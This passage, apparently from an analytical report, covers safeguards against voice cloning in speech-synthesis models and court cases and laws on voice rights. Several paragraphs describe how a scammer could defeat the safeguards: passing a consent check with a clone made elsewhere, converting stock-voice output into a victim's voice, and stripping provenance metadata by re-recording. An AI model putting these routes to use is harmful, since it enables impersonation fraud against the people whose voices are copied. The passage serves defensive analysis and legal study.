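Retraining a model for every new request takes a lot of computation. TruS, a system by Lee, Shin and Lee, avoids retraining by intervening while F5-TTS generates speech, and it needs only one recording of the person.

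TruS first averages the model's internal activations for clips of 30 other people. It then finds the direction *s* in which the protected person's activations *x* differ from that average, and subtracts the part of *x* that lies in this direction:

*x*′ = *x* − 1.2 (*x* · *s*) *s*

If *x* has a component of 5 in the person's direction, the new component is 5 − 1.2 × 5 = −1, which is slightly past zero. TruS makes this change only in the layers and generation steps where the person differs most from the average, because changing every layer led to more word errors for speakers from the training data.

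For ten people outside the training data, TruS reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488 and raised WER from 2.03% to 3.26%. The protection is quick to add but partial, and it is unclear whether a friend would still recognise the voice at a similarity of 0.488. In a separate test on emotional speech, TruS reduced similarity to the protected people from 0.217 to 0.131 and left the emotion almost unchanged. F5-TTS was cloning those speakers poorly even without TruS, given the starting similarity of 0.217.

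TruS leaves clones of other people's voices unchanged as long as it is applied only to speakers who have opted out. To do this, the service must keep a voice sample or embedding for each of those speakers and recognise when a user uploads a clip of one of them. Lee and colleagues report no loss for other speakers because they applied TruS only to people they already knew were on the opt-out list.

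Speaker recognition can fail badly. One of Lertpetchpun and colleagues' baselines used a speaker encoder to find clips of forgotten people and replace them with clips of others. With only one person to forget, similarity to everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.63, which suggests that the filter replaced nearly all the clips. When the filter was given each speaker's identity, similarity was 0.87 for other people and 0.63 for the forgotten speaker, as intended. A better encoder and threshold would help, but false matches become more likely as the number of people to forget grows.

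A list also works only for services that run the model on their own computers. If anyone can download the model, users can remove TruS or the filter, so Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed the model itself. But people who downloaded the original model earlier can still use it.

### Reading a consent statement aloud

A service with a consent check clones a voice only after the speaker has recorded a set statement, so people don't have to opt out.

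OpenAI requires two recordings to create a custom voice, according to its documentation. In the first, the speaker declares that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it for a synthetic voice model. OpenAI provides the wording of this statement in 16 languages and rejects recordings that depart from it. The second recording, of up to 60 seconds, is the sample that the model will copy. The system rejects it if the speaker does not match the one in the first recording.

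Someone who has only the victim's podcast or voicemail greeting cannot pass this check directly, because the victim has probably never said the sentence. The check needs no list of protected people and does not affect the quality of the speech. It would also have stopped most of the cloning for research datasets described earlier.

An attacker could get around the consent check by cloning the victim's voice with other software and having the clone read the consent sentence. The wording is public, so the attacker can prepare the recording in advance. OpenAI's instructions describe a check that the voices match, but not a check for synthetic speech in the consent recording. OpenAI also limits the feature to eligible customers and to 20 recorded voices per organisation, which may deter scammers more than the consent sentence does.

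Microsoft uses a more specific statement for its equivalent service. Speakers name themselves and the company that will use their recordings to create and use a synthetic version of their voice. This tells them who will control the clone and makes it harder for a different company to reuse the consent recording. OpenAI's statement names only OpenAI, not the customer who will decide what the voice says. Neither statement limits what the clone can be used for, so an actor who expects to voice a helpline could in principle hear the clone in an advertisement unless a separate contract forbids it.

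OpenAI does not require a consent recording for a voice designed from a written description. It prohibits users from asking to imitate a named person, but warns that the resulting voices may not be unique. A voice that resembles someone by chance would therefore be created without that person's consent.

### Marking the output

A watermark, such as the inaudible pattern that OpenVoice adds by default, does not prevent cloning. Lee and colleagues point out that it offers no protection while the misuse is happening. A person who answers a fraudulent call still hears a convincing voice, and the watermark helps them only if their phone or network checks for it.

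Like the GPT-4o classifier, a watermark requires no information about the person whose voice someone might copy, and a developer can add it to any amount of speech. It identifies the system that produced a recording, but not the person imitated or whether that person agreed. If the watermark also contains a customer number, it could lead an investigator to the account, which would be especially useful when a scammer typed the script and so left no recording of their own voice to trace.

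The absence of a watermark proves very little, because many generators do not add one and users can turn off OpenVoice's. OpenAI asks customers who design a voice to preserve watermarks and provenance metadata, which is information stored with a file about its origin. Honest customers may comply, but re-recording the sound on another device removes the metadata.

### Running a converter afterwards

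None of the methods that restrict a model's voices can stop a user from running its output through a separate voice converter. A scammer could have GPT-4o read a script in a stock voice, record the result, and use Seed-VC to give it the victim's timbre. OpenAI's classifier would not flag the speech, because it checks the audio before conversion, when the voice is still an approved one.

Unlearning fails in the same way. If Voicebox has been trained to unlearn Anna's voice, it produces clear speech in a random voice when given her clip, and a converter can then make that speech sound like her. With TruS, the converter has less to change because the output still partly resembles her. A consent check doesn't prevent this either, because the scammer can start with their own voice or a designed one.

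A watermark might survive voice conversion, depending on the converter. The converter generates a new waveform, so a watermark that withstands noise and MP3 compression may still not survive. A pattern too faint for people to hear is likely to disappear unless its designers trained it to survive conversion.

Developers could apply unlearning to converters too. In OpenVoice, for example, they could train the flow to respond to Anna's timbre vector as if it belonged to someone else. They would have to do this for every widely available converter, and the MIT licence lets anyone keep using and sharing the versions of OpenVoice that can copy her.

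## Consent in court: the voice actors' case against Lovo

Technical safeguards protect people only from systems whose developers adopt them. People whose voices end up in someone else's product can also sue, as two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, did in May 2024. They accuse Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, of turning recordings the actors had sold for limited purposes into commercial synthetic voices. The case never reached trial. The main ruling, from a federal judge in New York in July 2025, decided only which claims could go ahead, assuming the allegations were true.

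### Recordings sold for research and testing

Judge Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the actors' version of events. In October 2019, an anonymous user of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, asked Sage to record test scripts for radio advertisements. Sage asked how the client would use the recordings. The user, whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, replied that they would stay inside the company and "not require rights of any sort". Sage received $400.

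In May 2020, another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, asked Lehrman for recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that they would not be used for anything else, and delivered them for $1,200 only after receiving it.

In July 2023, the actors heard a podcast partly narrated by an artificial voice that sounded exactly like Lehrman's. The voice was "Kyle Snow", one of those in Lovo's text-to-speech service. They then found a clone of Sage's voice under the name "Sally Coleman". They allege that Kyle Snow was the service's default voice and that customers could have used it in hundreds of thousands of projects. They also allege that Lovo played one of Sage's original recordings next to the clone in a 2020 pitch to investors, then posted the presentation on YouTube.

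When the actors' lawyers demanded that Lovo stop, the company replied that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, with full permission. It added that the voices were unpopular and that it had removed them, which the actors dispute. Because Lovo had admitted using the recordings, the actors did not have to prove whose voices the clones imitated, which would have been difficult.

### Which claims survived

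Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. Oetken allowed about half of the main claims to continue.

| Claim | What the actors argued | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Lovo broke the promises in its Fiverr messages | Continued |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Lovo used their voices commercially without written consent | Continued |
| New York consumer protection law | Lovo misled subscribers about their rights to use the voices | Continued |
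| Copyright in Sage's recording | Lovo played the original recording to promote its product | Continued |
| Copyright, AI training | Lovo infringed their recordings by training its model on them | Dismissed, but the actors could try again |
| Copyright, cloned speech | The clones' speech infringed the original recordings | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Lovo misled customers about its connection with the actors | Dismissed |
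| Fraud and other common-law claims | Lovo deceived them and profited unfairly | Dismissed |

On the contract claim, Lovo argued that the Fiverr messages left out important terms and did not identify all the parties. New York requires written evidence of any agreement that cannot be completed within a year, such as a permanent limit on how a buyer may use a recording. Oetken found that the messages could meet this requirement and that a username could serve as a signature.

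Lovo also relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which normally transfer the copyright to the buyer. But for voice-overs, buyers get only basic rights, which exclude commercials, unless they pay for more, and Lovo conceded that it had not. The messages may have restricted its rights further.

Trademark law protects signs that identify a product's source. Lovo argued that a voice cannot be such a sign and that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments but still dismissed the claim, because voice actors sell their voices as the product itself. He compared them to Babe Ruth, whose daughters could not use trademark law to stop a publisher from printing his photograph in a baseball calendar. The photograph was part of the calendar's contents and did not indicate who had made the calendar. Oetken also worried that the actors' theory would let them sue a newcomer who happened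 to sound like them.

The federal false advertising claim failed partly because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. Lovo had also told subscribers that they were getting full commercial rights, but the federal provision does not cover false statements about licensing. New York's consumer protection law does, so the state claim based on that statement could proceed. Subscribers could be liable for using the voices, which made the service worth less than Lovo had promised. The actors were not Lovo's customers, but they could sue as competitors who had lost business.

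The alleged deception was not enough by itself to support the fraud claim. In New York, a fraud victim can recover only what the fraud cost them, not what they would have earned without it, and Lovo had paid the agreed fees. A secret intention to break a contractual promise is also generally treated as a matter of contract law rather than as fraud.

### A recording is not a voice

Copyright in a sound recording covers only the particular sounds in it. The US Copyright Act allows new recordings of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the original. When Sally Coleman, the clone of Sage's voice, is used to read a sentence that Sage never recorded, the result contains none of Sage's recorded sounds, however similar the voices are. The actors' copyright claim over the clones therefore failed. Sage's claim over the investor presentation survived because Lovo had played an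 actual recording.

New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice in the state for advertising or trade without their written consent. The law protects identity, so the person must be recognisable, but nobody needs to have copied a particular recording or photograph. The actors supplied statements from colleagues who recognised the voices, and Lovo had advertised its clones as practically indistinguishable from real voices. Judge Oetken held that giving the clones fictional names did not excuse the company.

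Lovo's main defence was that the law did not cover digital copies of living people's voices. New York had added a rule on "digital replicas" of the dead, and Lovo argued that this implied the living had no such protection. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a living person's portrait. The legislature therefore had no need to spell out that the living were protected, and the same reasoning applied to their voices.

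Cloning also affects the time limit for suing, which is normally one year from first publication. Lovo had published the clones well before May 2023, so a claim over a single old advertisement would have been too late. But republication restarts the time limit, and a text-to-speech system keeps producing new recordings. Oetken let the actors look for evidence that this exception applied.

### The training claim and Lovo's bankruptcy

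Oetken dismissed the training claim because the actors had not explained what training involved. They filed a more detailed version on July 31, 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. In it, they alleged that Lovo had converted their recordings into spectrograms to train its model, Genny.

Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called this speculation. It also argued that a spectrogram is only a chart of a sound's properties, so making one does not copy the sound. This argument seems weak because a vocoder can turn a suitable spectrogram back into speech, and the Copyright Act covers copies that recapture the original sounds "directly or indirectly". Software also normally has to copy an audio file into memory before it can compute a spectrogram.

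Lovo's stronger argument was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. The company argued that training served a completely different purpose from the original recordings and did not replace them. It added that the recordings had no market to harm, since the actors had made them only for internal or academic use. This market argument relied on the same restrictions that the actors accused Lovo of breaking, but it could still succeed, because this part of the fair-use test concerns the market for the recordings, and the actors' main loss is in the market for their services.

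The court never ruled on these arguments. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which normally means liquidation, on May 27, 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on the training claim.

The actors may recover little even if they eventually win. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate is too small to include a large award to the actors. They hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission, and Lovo had advertised that it built Genny with thousands of voices. Divided among 1,000 people, the company's assets would come to about $245 each before legal costs.

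Google and Meta face similar lawsuits. In August 2026, MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that both companies had asked federal judges to dismiss claims by audiobook narrators and others over the use of their voices to develop AI. In October, a California judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Google by David Greene, a former presenter on the American radio network NPR. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that the lawsuit concerns an AI voice in NotebookLM, a Google research tool. As in the Lovo case, the ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether they are true.

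### The Beijing decision

The Beijing Internet Court had already issued a final judgment in April 2024 on a text-to-speech voice made from an actor's recordings. The actor, publicly known only by the surname Yin, had made a recording for a cultural media company, which held the copyright. The company gave the audio to a software developer, which used a single recording to synthesize Yin's voice. The product then passed through other companies to an app that offered it to the public. Yin traced the voice from online videos back to the app and sued five companies.

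The media company and the developer argued that they had permission because the media company owned the recording and had authorised its use for AI. According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, which translates the court's own account, this argument failed because copyright in the recording did not include the right to let others use Yin's voice for AI. That required Yin's informed consent, which neither company had obtained.

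Lovo's position was even weaker because it may not have owned the recordings. But the Beijing ruling suggests that the dispute over Fiverr's terms matters less than it appears, because even if Lovo had bought the full copyright, New York law would still have required the actors' written consent to use their voices commercially.

Under the Beijing court's test, a synthetic voice is identifiable if its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style lead the general public or people in the relevant field to associate it with a particular person. The judges compared the voices and found them highly consistent. They also knew that the developer had used nobody else's voice to make the product.

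Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. According to the case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the court awarded 250,000 yuan after considering the circumstances, the price of similar products and how often people had played the recordings. China Daily puts the award at $34,500. The media company and the developer had to pay it jointly. The app's operator owed no damages because it had bought the voice at a reasonable price and had no reason to doubt that the voice was authorised, but both the operator and the developer had to apologise to Yin.

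Nobody appealed. In 2025, China's Supreme People's Court selected the decision as a model case, which guides other judges but does not bind them the way a precedent would in the United States.

### When nobody admits whose voice it is

A court in Chengdu reached the opposite result in December 2024. A voice actor claimed that "Meng Shuai", a synthetic voice in an app, copied his own. The patent and trademark firm Marks & Clerk reports that the actor submitted four voice comparisons showing 88–95% similarity, while the company submitted two showing 63% and 65%. The company said it had used open-source or properly licensed recordings and had not cloned any individual.

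The judges did not accept the actor's comparisons as proof. They listened to the voices and found some similarity, but not enough for the general public to connect Meng Shuai with the actor. They added that people must tolerate similar voices "within reasonable limits".

The Chengdu court had good reason to distrust the percentages, because similarity scores depend heavily on the encoder and the recordings. The rest of its decision is harder to defend. Few people outside the industry can recognize a typical voice actor's voice, so a test based on recognition by the general public mainly protects celebrities. The Beijing test also counts recognition by advertisers and producers, who decide whether to hire the actor or use a clone. The Chengdu court also did not require the company to disclose its training recordings, which could have shown whether it had used the actor's voice.

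The cases may therefore differ as much because of evidence as because of law. In the Beijing case, no one disputed where the voice came from, and Lovo had acknowledged the origin of its two voices in a letter. An actor facing a company that denies using their voice has to show a resemblance first, then find out what happened inside the company.

### Analysis: the people behind a converted recording

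The Lovo and Beijing cases both concerned text-to-speech voices, so applying them to voice conversion is analysis rather than settled law. Suppose an advertising agency has a TTS system read a script in a stock voice based on a real actor. The agency then uses a podcast clip to convert the speech into a well-known presenter's voice, and publishes the advertisement in New York without asking the actor or the presenter.

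The presenter, as the reference speaker, has the strongest claim because listeners recognise the voice, the use is commercial, and there is no written consent. Starting from a stock voice would not help the agency, because the law protects the identity that listeners hear. A licence to reuse the podcast would not help much either, since the Beijing court treated permission to use the voice as a separate matter. The presenter would probably have no copyright claim over the advertisement, since the converter generates new sounds.

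A donor speaker in an anonymised dataset has an interest similar to the voice actors' but a less certain claim. New York's law applies only to advertising and trade, and one donor among hundreds may be hard to recognise. The readers whose voices were used to build the Turkish speech recogniser have an even weaker claim, because the recogniser does not produce speech.

If conversion works well, listeners won't recognize the stock voice's actor in the advertisement, so a claim based on identity would probably fail. In another Beijing case, a company took a video blogger's clips and replaced his face but kept his costume, movements and camera work. The court held that the company had not infringed his rights in his likeness, because viewers would identify someone else. But it also held that the company had processed his personal information without consent when it altered the videos.

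With synthetic source speech, even that second claim would be harder to make, because the agency never handled a recording of the actor. The actor's best protection is the contract with the TTS company, which could forbid customers from converting the voice. Without such a clause, the actor may have no control over which identity the agency adds to the speech.

Source leakage could change this, since an actor who was still recognisable could bring the same kind of claim as the presenter. The Beijing test also includes intonation and pronunciation style, which conversion largely preserves, so an actor with a very distinctive delivery might be identifiable even after the timbre had changed. New York's law may help such an actor less, because Oetken distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing a few of its attributes.

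If the agency had converted a human recording instead, the owner of that recording might also have a copyright claim. The Copyright Act gives owners control over new works that alter the actual sounds of a recording. The agency would reply that the converter had generated entirely new sounds. Neither the Lovo opinion nor the Beijing decision settles the question.

The agency ran the converter and chose the presenter's clip, so it could not plausibly say it did not know whose voice it was using. Its position is therefore worse than that of a Lovo subscriber who picked the Kyle Snow voice from a menu. Even the subscriber could be liable in New York, because a company's false promise of commercial rights does not replace the actor's consent. In Beijing, a buyer who had good reason to trust the seller had to apologise but did not have to pay damages.

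Hiring someone else to make the advertisement might not protect the client either. In a later case, the Beijing Internet Court held a bookseller jointly liable for a promotional video in which a livestreamer used an AI version of an education expert's voice. The bookseller had profited from the video and not checked it properly.

The developers of OpenVoice and Seed-VC are less directly involved in the cloning than Lovo, which made and sold specific clones. They released general voice conversion tools and did not choose the presenter. Their liability may depend on newer laws that deal with the tools themselves.

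### Laws on voices and labels

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is one of those laws. It protects a person's voice in recordings, whether real or simulated. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. The developer of a general converter would have a reasonable defence because the software has many lawful uses, but a model trained to imitate one named singer without permission would be much harder to defend.

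California and New York have also restricted contracts that allow digital replicas of performers' voices. Under the California law, in force since January 2025, a clause that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person can be unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent them. Such rules address a gap in OpenAI's and Microsoft's consent statements, which do not limit what a cloned voice may be used to say.

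The United States has no general federal right in a person's voice. The NO FAKES Act, as introduced in Congress in April 2025, would create one. It covers highly realistic, computer-generated copies that people can readily identify as a particular individual, so it would apply to converted speech as well as direct cloning. It would let people act against those who publish unauthorised copies and against products designed primarily to make them. Online platforms would have to remove copies after receiving a valid complaint.

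The European Union's AI Act focuses on telling listeners that speech is artificial. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark their output in a form that software can detect. People who use AI to make a deepfake, including audio that falsely appears to be a real person speaking, must disclose that it is artificial. The version adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. The disclosure duty does not apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes, and it is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work.

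A label does not establish consent, which remains largely a matter for other laws, including national ones. In August 2025, for example, a Berlin court ruled for a voice actor whose voice a YouTube creator had imitated with AI. Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator* explains that the court based its decision on the constitutional right of personality, which includes a right to one's own voice.

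In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to protect people against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. People could object to the publication of an imitation without showing that anyone had used it to sell something. The protection would therefore cover a humiliating clip shared for fun, which New York's law on advertising and trade might not cover. It would last until 50 years after the person's death.

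People in Britain have no general legal right in their own voices. Performers have rights in recordings of their performances, but these rights, like American copyright, do not cover new speech that merely sounds like them. An actor can rely on a contract or data protection law, or try to show that an advertisement misled people into thinking the actor had endorsed the product. Equity, the performers' union, has campaigned since 2022 for the law to protect performers from unauthorised AI imitations.

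### Free expression and research

A right in one's voice could restrict speech unrelated to fraud or advertising. A satirist may want to make a politician appear to say something absurd, and a documentary may need to recreate a speech that nobody recorded. Most of these laws and proposals make some allowance for such uses. New York's law does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, and the NO FAKES Act has exceptions for news, commentary and parody.

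Exceptions help less when someone has to apply them quickly, because a platform that receives a complaint about a parody may find it safer to remove the clip than to judge whether it is lawful. This is a good reason to penalise false complaints and let creators challenge removals, but it does not justify leaving people with no remedy. A claim of satire can also fail in court. The Berlin court rejected all of the YouTube creator's defences, which were satire, artistic freedom and free speech.

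Voices can also resemble each other by accident. An actor should not lose work because a more famous person has a similar voice, and a company may design an artificial voice that happens to sound like someone. The Chengdu court's call for tolerance makes sense in such cases, but it should depend on evidence that the resemblance is accidental, which usually only the company has. Requiring the company to show how it made the voice would protect honest developers without forcing actors to prove what the company did.

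Researchers can object that they cannot get permission from every speaker in a large collection, and that their work harms almost nobody. The law already gives them some freedom. New York's law covers only uses in advertising and trade, so it probably doesn't apply to most academic experiments. China's Civil Code allows necessary use of already public portraits for scientific research, and it extends its portrait rules to voices. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

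The Lovo case shows why such exemptions should depend on how recordings are used rather than on the stated reason for collecting them. Lehrman also agreed to provide recordings for research. If a university releases cloned voices under a licence that permits commercial use, a company can put them in a product without contacting the speakers. Research groups that restrict access to their clips, as the HEAR researchers did, have a better claim to an exemption than those that release them for any purpose.
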